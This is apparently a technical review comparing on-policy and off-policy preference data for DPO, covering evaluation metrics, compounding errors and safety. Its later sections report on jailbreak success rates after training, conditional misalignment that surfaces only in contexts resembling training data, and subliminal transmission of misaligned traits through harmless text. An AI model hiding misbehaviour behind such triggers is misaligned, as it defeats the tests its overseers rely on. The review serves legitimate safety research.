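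The human comparisons involved summaries from many different policies. As a control, Swamy and colleagues built a new dataset from the SFT model's own summaries and had GPT-4o label them. In the first round, online and offline DPO then did about equally well. This suggests that the source of the responses had contributed to the original gap, though the labels had changed as well. A further online round, with new samples from the DPO policy, still improved the policy, so fresh samples were useful later on even when the model had written its whole offline dataset.

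### Where the predictions differ

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, removing that difference should remove the benefit. In the first of two tests of this, Swamy and colleagues used two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. An online round improved the DPO policy by about 1 point at most. Compounding error would produce the same result, because two words leave almost no room for mistakes to build up.

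The second test distinguishes between the explanations better. It kept summaries at their usual length but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words from a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A good judge would have to predict the reference text, and a model that could do that could also write it, so judging is as hard as writing in this test. The online round gave no improvement, though another pass of offline DPO gave a small one.

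Compounding error alone doesn't predict this result, because the summaries were as long as before and an early mistake had as many later words to affect. But a reward model that had learned ROUGE-L badly would also give poor labels, and the imitation argument implies a benefit only if the judge knows what the policy should have done. The result is stronger evidence against the claim that a policy's own samples are useful in themselves than against compounding error with a good judge.

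The judging account also predicts that the online advantage should disappear with enough preference data, because the policy would eventually learn from the pairs everything the judge has learned. If compounding error is the cause, the advantage could persist as long as the extra pairs still lack the policy's mistakes. Swamy and colleagues didn't see the advantage shrink in the range they tested, which they attribute to having too little data. Both accounts predict a larger advantage on long tasks that require planning, so finding one wouldn't show which account is right.

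Tang and colleagues' shuffled data are also a problem for the judging account. The proxy had already labeled every pair, so its judgments were available to the offline learner. If the benefit came only from having a simple judge, the order of the pairs should have mattered less. Swamy and colleagues doubt that on-policy samples make optimization easier, because both of their versions use DPO, but the shuffling result suggests that on-policy samples sometimes do make it easier with a contrastive loss.

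### Replacing the model that wrote the data

A more direct test of whether authorship matters keeps the training recipe and changes the model that writes the responses. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) ran this test in seven European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in each language. A reward model scored them, and the best became the chosen response, while one scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. The researchers then repeated the procedure with responses from the smaller aya-3B and trained EuroLLM-9B on those.

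The table gives the change in EuroLLM-9B's average score on a set of language benchmarks, in points, after DPO on one language at a time or on all seven together:

| Test language | One language, own responses | One language, aya-3B's | All languages, own responses | All languages, aya-3B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
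| Spanish | −1.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +3.6 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Mean | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require on-policy data and that who wrote the responses, rather than their quality, causes the difference. Their results support this less firmly. When the model was trained on one language at a time, the entire difference in mean gain between the two sources came from Italian, where a single benchmark rose by 9.4 points after training on the model's own responses. Without Italian, the mean gain is about 0.2 points for both sources. The evidence is more consistent for training on all languages together, where the model's own responses did better in five of the seven languages, each time by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

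The experiment doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the responses from the effect of their quality. The reward model gave aya-3B's responses lower scores on average, so the outside data were also worse. The researchers also sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7. A low temperature makes a model's responses more alike, which probably made the chosen and rejected ones differ less. A fair test would need an outside model whose responses are equally good and equally varied.

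They also compared offline and online DPO, though only on Danish and with 16 responses per prompt for online DPO. Offline DPO on the model's own saved responses gained about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. They suspect that the online policy exploited the reward model's biases, and call the result suggestive. It at least shows that replacing a model's own saved responses with fresh ones doesn't always help.

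*Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found that replacing outside images with the model's own made no difference when training for image generation. The study trained Janus-Pro-7B with DPO on either 288 pairs of real photographs and generated images or 153 pairs of the model's own images. The model's score for matching images to captions started at 26.87 and fell slightly in both cases, by 0.13 with the photographs and 0.16 with its own images. Neither dataset taught the model anything useful, so the comparison can't show whether the source of the images matters when training works.

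*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on protein structures, with the same number of evaluations from a scoring oracle for each, and found a large online advantage. It measured results by TM-score, which rates how closely two structures match, with a maximum of 1. With 100 evaluations, the two methods scored almost the same. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. These figures come from one protein and five runs per setting. The online version also got new judgments from the oracle itself, whereas Tang and colleagues' online policy had only a proxy trained on old labels.

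### What changes along with the data

The choice of labeler can easily distort these comparisons. In online AI feedback, introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2024, the current policy writes two responses to each prompt and another language model picks the better one. Human raters preferred the results to those of offline DPO. But the labeling model's judgments may reflect information missing from the stored preferences, so a gain can come from better labels as well as from using the current policy's responses. Sun and colleagues, and Li and Khashabi, avoided this problem by using the same model to label responses from both sources.

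Extra computation is harder to equalize. Swamy and colleagues matched the number of gradient steps, but their online version also required generating and scoring 25 summaries for every prompt. Training on the best and worst of 25 gives a better chosen response, and a wider gap between the chosen and rejected responses, than training on an ordinary pair. Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues would both expect that to help. Some of the 10-to-12-point lead could therefore come from selection, which a developer could also apply to responses from other models.

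Response quality often changes when a different model writes the responses, as it did with aya-3B. Variety often changes too, because replacing a pool of models with the policy itself reduces the number of models writing responses. Curci and colleagues found that this number can affect DPO even when every response is off-policy. Comparisons of whole algorithms are even harder to interpret because, for example, a test of PPO against offline DPO changes both the optimizer and the data and can't show which one mattered.

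Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment has the fewest of these problems, because its two versions use the same responses, labels, loss and number of pairs. But the same starting model wrote the data and learned from it, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing and doesn't test whether it matters which model wrote the responses. A researcher could test this by saving the data from one model's online run and training another model of similar ability on it in the same order. If the second model learned almost as much as it did from its own online run, authorship would matter little once the data improved at the right pace. If it learned much less, the difference would come from which model wrote the responses, since the order, labeler and number of pairs would be the same.

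## Why tests on fixed responses can miss failures in generation

Developers usually monitor a DPO run by its loss, reward margin and pairwise accuracy. The reward margin is $\beta[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)]$, the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. All three depend only on the log-probabilities of stored responses, so, like off-policy training, they miss the responses the model itself generates. Holding out some pairs for validation doesn't help, because those responses also came from other models.

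A policy can therefore score perfectly while mostly writing a response that appears in none of the pairs, as the C-heavy policy did. We also can't use these numbers to distinguish the repairing policy from the non-repairing one in the orbits example.

Pairwise accuracy can be misleading even for the stored responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) distinguishes it from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs where the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In the Canberra example, the reference model gave the right answer a probability of 0.10 and the wrong one 0.20. If training moves these to 0.12 and 0.15, the right answer has the higher log-ratio (0.18 against −0.29), so the pair counts as correct under pairwise accuracy, but the policy still writes "Sydney" more often than "Canberra".

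With $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.659 before the ranking flips. Rankings of longer responses can be much harder to flip. If both responses have 200 tokens and the rejected one's average log-probability per token is 0.1 higher, the loss has to fall to 0.127. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly.

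### Better classifiers, worse writers

Tang and colleagues used the policies from their online and offline runs to classify the original pairs, and treated the golden model's labels as correct. Offline training raised pairwise accuracy from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online policies wrote better responses, even though their accuracy stayed around or just below 50%.

The online policies never trained on the fixed pairs used in the test. Each time a policy improved, new samples replaced the ones it had just learned to rank. Its accuracy on the fixed pairs is therefore weak evidence about the responses it now writes.

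The offline policies did train on the pairs, and their accuracy also correlated little with win rate. But the data points were checkpoints from one run per task, and win rates tended to rise before they fell, so the weak overall correlation could result from a positive correlation early in training and a negative one later.

Chen and colleagues found that pattern with ranking accuracy when they followed Pythia 2.8B through one pass of DPO. They measured win rate by having a GPT-4 judge compare the model's answers to 500 prompts with a baseline's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights stayed close to the reference model. As the weights moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still improving, so a developer watching for ordinary overfitting would have seen no reason to stop training. The result comes from one fairly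 small model and one dataset, and the two measures may diverge at a quite different point with other models or data.

In another test, Tang and colleagues had each policy classify pairs of its own samples. None of the policies, including the online ones, did significantly better than chance. In theory, an optimal policy would rank all such pairs correctly if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the online policies were still far from optimal.

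In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give a more general reason to prefer win rates. They require a measure to score responses higher when judges like them more, and to weight each response by how often the model writes it. They prove that only win rates, or averages of a rescaled preference probability, satisfy both conditions. Pairwise accuracy fails the second condition because it counts a pair equally whether the model writes those responses often or never.

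They also show that a lower DPO loss can go with a lower win rate even if the policy generates fresh responses throughout training, so which model wrote the responses explains only part of the mismatch. The loss measures how well the log-ratios predict the labels, not how good the responses are. They advise choosing checkpoints by something other than loss.

Papers still cite pairwise accuracy as evidence that training worked. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports that pairwise accuracy rose from 50.18% to 57.41% after DPO. It scored the SFT model by plain log-probability and the DPO model by log-ratio, so the scoring rule changed along with the model.

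### Risk on stored and generated responses

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, a mostly philosophical paper, gives the distinction a mathematical form. Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Let $q$ be the distribution that the stored responses come from. The two risks are

$$R_{\text{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim q}[\ell(x,y)],\qquad R_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell(x,y)]$$

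with the same prompts in both. The difference between them depends on the total variation distance, which for each prompt is

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_y\big|\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-q(y\mid x)\big|$$

This distance, averaged over prompts, is the most by which the policy and the source can differ in the probability of any set of responses. The harmful responses are one such set, so $R_{\text{gen}}$ can exceed $R_{\text{fixed}}$ by at most the distance. (Razeghi prints a bound twice as large, which is valid but looser than necessary for a loss between 0 and 1.)

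Suppose 1% of the stored responses are harmful and the distance is 0.3. The risk in use can then be as high as 31%:

| Responses | Share of stored responses | Share of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99% | 69% |
| Harmful, of a kind found in the data | 1% | 1% |
| Harmful, of a kind absent from the data | 0% | 30% |

$R_{\text{fixed}}$ would be 1% for any policy, because it is computed only from the responses in the file. The bound is therefore relevant to a developer who checks responses from an earlier checkpoint or another model and assumes that the trained policy will behave similarly. It doesn't cover pairwise accuracy, which depends on the policy but measures ranking instead of harm.

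Over long responses, the distance quickly becomes too large for the bound to be useful. In the two-word example used for coverage, it reaches about 0.88 over 200 tokens. The real difference in risk would usually be much smaller, since most differences in wording are harmless, but a test on stored responses can't establish that.

### The reward-generation gap

*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mismatch between training and generation within individual responses. The first tokens a model generates influence all the later ones, and they are also predicted with the least certainty. The DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of all tokens with equal weight, so the first ten tokens of a 300-token response supply only a thirtieth of the terms. Training can therefore widen the margin between the preferred and rejected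 responses as wholes while barely changing how the policy begins a response.

To check how early quality is decided, the researchers took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and cut both responses after the same number of tokens. Two models then completed these prefixes, and a reward model scored the results. Even with short prefixes, completions scored higher when they started from the chosen response than from the rejected one. The difference grew with longer prefixes, but by less and less.

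Their remedy, POET, truncates the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and then runs ordinary DPO. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 120, training uses the first 120 tokens of each. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval (length-controlled) and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries.

| Starting model | Who wrote the pairs | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, POET | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, POET |
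|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT only | Other models | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT only | Other models | 16.9 | 28.4 | 18.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The model itself | 65.9 | 70.4 | 36.3 | 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | The model itself | 78.4 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 |

The gains are largest with other models' responses. This could be because POET reduces harm from off-policy data, or because the starting models in those rows are weaker and have more room to improve. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, POET made answers about 19% shorter, lowered the Arena-Hard score, and reduced the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 63.3% to 58.2%.

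The early tokens probably don't explain most of the improvement either. SamPO, an earlier method, reduces DPO's length bias by using a random subset of tokens, with no preference for early ones. It raised the Mistral score from 12.9% to 22.4%, which is most of POET's gain. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight, reached only 15.1%. Cutting each response to half its own length, which keeps the beginnings but leaves the lengths unequal, gave 17.2%. Equal length seems to matter more than emphasis on early tokens, at least for DPO.

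Some evidence points the other way. SimPO, a variant of DPO, already averages log-probabilities over tokens, so length should matter less. SamPO didn't improve SimPO, but POET raised SimPO's Mistral score from 20.0% to 24.2%. The beginnings of responses from policies trained with POET also scored higher under a reward model.

POET requires the chosen response to still be better after the cut. In one SimPO experiment where this held for 93.8% of pairs, the score dropped by 2.8 points. Xiao and colleagues warn against using POET where the end of a response decides its quality, as in mathematics. POET also still trains only on text from the stored responses, so a policy may learn to start better and make fewer early mistakes without learning what to do after making one.

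### What a win rate leaves out

Win rates are based on the policy's own responses, but only to the test prompts. Tang and colleagues drew their test prompts from the training set, kept responses short, and used the labeling model as the judge. Chen and colleagues also tested on training prompts. Those choices suit a controlled experiment, but they leave out unfamiliar requests and long answers, where prefixes missing from the preference data would probably do the most damage.

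Sharing a judge between training and evaluation is a problem in ordinary practice too. GPT-4 wrote some of UltraFeedback's responses and scored all of them, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval. If both models favor the same habit, such as turning a short answer into a list, a policy can learn the habit from the labels and then win comparisons because of it. AlpacaEval's length correction removes only the advantage that comes from length. Using a judge from another model family would reduce the problem, and using questions with checkable answers would reduce it further.

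Rare failures nearly vanish in an average. One nonsensical answer among AlpacaEval's 805 lowers the win rate by about a tenth of a point.

Most of these tests also stop after one answer. In a conversation, the model's first answer becomes part of the prefix for its second, so a mistake in the first can affect later answers too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that went wrong in a conversation did not recover. A single-turn win rate would count only the first wrong answer.

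### Restarting from a mistake

A more direct test is to give a model different prefixes and compare its continuations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) did this with a transformer trained on Wikipedia in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. The model continued either real article text or text it had written itself. They then divided the quality score of the continuations after real text by the score after the model's own text, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse when continuing its own text.

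With BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a text shares with real text, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, with no upward trend. When they shuffled the words of the real prefixes, the ratio rose from 1.059 to 1.102 as the prefixes got longer, so the measure could detect damage. The model still wrote fairly good text from the shuffled prefixes, which they call self-recovery.

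This is evidence against the idea that every language model drifts into gibberish. It is much weaker evidence about factual or logical mistakes, because fluent text that builds on a false statement can still get a good BLEU score. The model also had no preference training.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task where every step has a right answer. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

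A constant error rate alone would make long tasks fail more often, but the model's accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors increased.

Increasing model size reduced the problems caused by a long history but not those caused by errors in it. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which each have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse as the share of errors rose. In these tests, mistakes made further mistakes more likely, which is the central claim of the compounding-error argument.

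The exception was the Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before they answer and stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of errors, which would fit the case for training a model on its own behavior. But their earlier reasoning is also removed from the prompt between turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier totals. Removing the history helped the ordinary models too, so the experiment doesn't show that the training made the difference.

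The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* ran a similar test on Qwen3 models with a counter that only goes up by one, and the count stayed correct where the running total had gone wrong.

A model can fail to recover from an error that it knows how to correct. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own output. Its "blind spot" rate, for errors that a model could correct in someone else's text but not in its own, averaged 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Models that had seen few corrections in training rarely began one after their own errors. Polished responses from a stronger model might also contain few corrections, but these studies didn't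 vary the source of the preference data, so they can't link it to poor recovery.

A researcher could add a restart test to the experiment on chains of arithmetic or logic steps, which compares copies of one model trained on pairs from different sources:

1. Collect each copy's failed responses.
2. Cut each response just after its first mistake, and have the same policy continue from there several times.
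3. Repeat this from just before the mistake, and again with the mistake corrected.
4. Record how often each policy ends with the right answer.

The recovery rate is the success rate of restarts from just after the mistake. The other restarts show how hard the rest of the task was regardless of the mistake. Zhao and Yu's takeovers were similar to this test, but the teacher continued from each state instead of the student, so they measured whether the state was recoverable, not whether the student could recover from it.

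Researchers should also test how well each policy recovers from the other policies' mistakes. A good policy may make mistakes only on hard steps, so its recovery rate could look worse than that of a policy that often makes mistakes on easy ones. Researchers would need about 400 mistaken prefixes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 50% and 40%.

Long agent tasks, such as repairing software or running an online shop, would show whether the difference matters in use. The usual measure is the time horizon from METR, an independent evaluator: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. A longer horizon can come from fewer first mistakes or from better recovery, so telling them apart would require the same restarts from the logs. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors led to later ones on three agent benchmarks,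 including household tasks and online shopping.

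## Safety failures that ordinary tests may not reveal

A model can score well on general benchmarks and still give harmful answers to adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues used both kinds of test to compare several sources of preference data. Average benchmark scores barely changed with the source, but attack success rates changed by tens of percentage points.

### Seven ways to build the pairs

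Wang and colleagues used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first ran SFT on all six with 50,000 samples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset whose responses come from Alpaca models of three sizes. They then built preference pairs for the same 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and ran three passes of DPO on each set. The table gives attack success rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o. "Own" means the model being trained.

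| Chosen / rejected response | What decides the label | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from SafeRLHF / own | Source | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o / own | Source | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger open model / own | Source | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best / worst from the six models | Reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
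| Best / worst from 11 models | Reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Original SafeRLHF pair | People | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best / worst of own responses | Reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 56% of the test prompts after training with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and its own as rejected, but to 16% after training with its own responses as both chosen and rejected. With 100 test prompts, this 40-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The other five models had gaps of 29 to 49 points in the same direction. Training on the model's own responses was also safer when the experiment was repeated with prompts from HH-RLHF.

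On five general benchmarks, no model's average differed by more than 2 points between preference data sources, but some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 47% on MMLU and 39% on TruthfulQA after training on original pairs. After training on GPT-4o's responses and its own, it scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA, while its average fell by one point.

The benchmark scores come from copies of the models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, and the attack rates come from copies trained on SafeRLHF prompts, so the study doesn't show a single model that keeps its general ability and fails the safety test. It also gives no attack rates from before DPO. Without them, we can't tell whether training on GPT-4o's responses made the models less safe or improved their safety less than training on their own responses did.

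The ranking changes under a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. By this measure, attacks on Llama-2-7B trained on its own responses succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 10% when GPT-4o judged the responses. The pool of 11 models had the lowest rate by the phrase measure for five of the six models and tied with the model's own responses for the sixth. This measure counts even a harmless answer as a successful attack if it lacks a standard refusal phrase, so GPT-4o is probably the better judge. But the claim that a model's own responses beat a large, filtered pool depends on using GPT-4o as the judge. The three sets that always reject the model's own response did worst on average by both measures.

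### Why the mixed pairs did worst

The original SafeRLHF pairs are the most useful comparison for the question of authorship. Other models wrote both responses, yet Llama-3.1-8B's attack rate was 27%, less than half the rate with GPT-4o's responses and its own. All six models did better with the original pairs than with the mixed ones, even though half the responses in the mixed pairs were on-policy. Off-policy text as such is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and unlike sources within a pair are a better candidate. (The earlier SFT on SafeRLHF samples had probably made the original responses more familiar to the models, which weakens the comparison somewhat.)

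The pools also often pair responses from two different models, but their attack rates were closer to those of the original pairs, which narrows down the explanation further. In the three worst sets, the label depends only on the response's source, so the model's own response is always rejected, even when it is a good refusal. In the other four sets, a person or a reward model compared the responses.

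Using good refusals as rejected responses need not be harmful in theory. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 60% of the time and GPT-4o refuses it 90% of the time. Under Pan and colleagues' formula for ideal DPO, training with GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the model's own as rejected would raise the refusal rate to 90% with $\beta=1$, and to nearly 100% with $\beta=0.1$. If GPT-4o did refuse more often, the high attack rates must come from actual training departing from this ideal. Training may lower the probability of the model's own refusals without making GPT-4o's much more likely, so that the probability moves to other answers. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they don't report how often each source refused.

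They suggest instead that the models learned a shortcut. The DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, but fell slowly when the model being trained wrote both the chosen and rejected ones. They used $\beta=0.1$, so a loss of 0.01 would mean that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's had grown by a factor of about $10^{20}$ since the start of training. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, while its scores for two responses from the same model overlapped.

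Neither the fast drop in loss nor the classifier's accuracy proves that the cue was superficial. Both would also occur if GPT-4o always refused and the model always complied, which is a difference that matters for safety. The results suggest a shortcut because attack rates were also high. Curci and colleagues found a similar pattern on general tasks when two fixed models wrote every pair.

Across models and datasets, attack rates were lowest when the classifier had moderate difficulty. Wang and colleagues infer that very easy pairs encourage shortcuts and very hard ones provide too weak a signal. The evidence is correlational, and the easiest pairs were also the ones labeled by source.

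They then tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs of human-chosen and own responses, which had given an attack rate of 51%:

- Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%.
- Removing list symbols, speaker labels and other formatting gave 60%.
- Keeping only pairs whose responses GPT-4 rated equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%.

Each difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so none of the controls had a clear effect. Probably none of these cues is the main cause on its own, but the researchers didn't remove all three together, and the model could still use word choice or tone. A more direct test would keep the same mixed pairs and let a reward model choose the better response in each. Wang and colleagues describe this test but don't include it in their full table of attack rates.

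Training on a model's own responses doesn't guarantee safety either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model that complied with harmful requests. At least one used pairs the model had written itself, and none changed its compliance. According to the report, reward margin and accuracy can be good in training even when the model's behavior doesn't change.

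Results from other kinds of safety training, which did not use preference pairs, are more favorable to on-policy data. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), models trained on their own current responses resisted nearly 99% of attacks, against 87% for SFT on data prepared in advance. The two methods also had different training objectives, so the data may not explain the whole gap. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes part of the loss of general ability during safety training to off-policy data.

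### Bad behavior that depends on the context

Attack tests can miss a failure that occurs only in a particular context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studies models that behave well in standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles their training data.

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One remedy is an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training that asks for the bad behavior. Training then has less effect on how the model behaves without that instruction. But the bad behavior can return when a later prompt contains the instruction or something like it.

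To see whether the source of the data affects this, Dubiński and colleagues ran the following experiment:

1. Five models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-8B) wrote deliberately wrong answers to 5,062 trivia questions.
2. For each question, the researchers ranked the five answers by how probable they were under the model they were about to train. Rank 1 was the most probable and rank 5 the least.
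3. They made one dataset from each rank and trained three copies of the model on each by SFT, with an inoculation prompt in every example.
4. They asked the trained models open-ended questions that had nothing to do with trivia, with and without the inoculation prompt.

When the test included the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on rank 1. The rate rose to 8.7% at rank 4, then fell to 7.4% at rank 5. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% at rank 1 to 15.8% at rank 4.

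The increase appeared only in models trained with the inoculation prompt. Copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained without it gave misaligned answers 18% to 25% of the time, and the rate fell slightly toward the less probable ranks. Off-policy data therefore made the inoculation prompt less effective, rather than making the training more harmful in general. A plausible reason is that the prompt already gets a model to write wrong answers in its own way, so training on such answers changes the model little. Another model's wrong answers are less probable even with the prompt, so training on them changes the model more.

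The ranks differ in content as well as probability. Smaller or less similar models wrote most of the rank 5 answers, which may also have been stranger. In other experiments, the researchers compared a model's own responses with those of one other model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers when the test prompt matched or closely resembled the training context.

| Model trained | Training data | Own responses | Another model's responses |
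|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Wrong trivia answers | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, same filter | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, different filter | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Wrong trivia answers, longer inoculation prompt | 2.1 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Wrong trivia answers, longer inoculation prompt | 15.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code requested for teaching | 0 | 8.0 |

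A model's own responses helped a lot in four of the six cases and hardly at all in the other two, both with Qwen3-32B. The filters may explain part of this. The filter in the first two rows discarded any answer containing a word that began with "a", which removed 78% of Qwen3-32B's answers. The remaining answers were less typical of the model. The filter in the third row removed only 55%, and the benefit there was large. Developers who keep only a model's best and worst responses to a prompt also select from its output, so even their "on-policy" pairs may be less typical of the model.

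Having the model that writes the answers reason at length first can also reduce the problem. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote this way, the rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% with the reasoning included and to 6.3% with it removed.

All of this training was supervised and used answers chosen to be bad, so the rates are weak evidence about DPO on ordinary preference data. The results still give a reason to test models in contexts that resemble their training data. If harmful preferences enter a dataset together with a recognizable format, the policy could learn to follow them only in that format. Ranking preference pairs by their probability under the starting model and repeating the experiment with DPO would show whether off-policy pairs make this more likely.

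Mixing good and bad data can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but 25% were misaligned when it was instructed to format them like code. Preference datasets also combine material from many sources, so a problem confined to one source could be just as hard to find.

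### Traits passed on through harmless text

A model can also pick up another model's traits from text that doesn't mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. In the usual demonstration, a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on the numbers starts to prefer owls. If preference data can do the same, a developer could remove every harmful response from a dataset and still pass on harmful behavior.

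Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of the feedback on it. They made a teacher misaligned by training it on harmful responses in one narrow area. A student that started from the same original model then learned to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token in harmless text. The researchers kept the teacher fixed and changed which model wrote the text. The other writers had received the same harmful training as the teacher. These are the percentages of misaligned answers from the student afterward:

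| Teacher and student | Text by Qwen3-14B | Text by OLMo-3-7B | Text by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 62.4 | 59.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.0 | 57.5 | 60.4 |

Text from a different model family reduced the rate by at most 3.5 points. The experiment shows that changing which model writes the text gives little protection when the feedback comes from a misaligned model. It doesn't show that the trait crossed from one family to another through the text, because the teacher and student shared a starting model and the teacher's probabilities were available at every token. DPO has no teacher that supplies these probabilities.

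Training the student on its own responses didn't protect it either. When the student wrote the text and the misaligned teacher scored each token, 41.2% of the Llama student's answers were misaligned on a broader test, compared with 29.8% after SFT on the teacher's responses. The pattern was the same for the Qwen and OLMo students. Removing misaligned responses before each update made almost no difference. Changing the prompts mattered much more. The Llama student's average misalignment rate on another set of tests fell from 67.2% with general questions to 24.5% with mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

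In preference training, the labeler is the closest equivalent to the teacher. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that preference labels can pass on a preference for a particular animal to the model being trained. DPO transmitted the preference more strongly than SFT for cats and lions, and a second round of training strengthened it. Training a model on its own responses wouldn't protect it from a labeler with a hidden preference.

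Evidence is mixed on whether traits transfer between unrelated models through text alone. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer when a Qwen model trained on number sequences from an OLMo model. The Qwen model named cats as its favorite animal 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training, and its preferences for dogs and tigers also fell. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer between small Pythia and OLMo models, though not for every trait in every setting. Most preference data comes from models unrelated to the one being trained, so these results suggest a smaller risk than with data from a closely related model.

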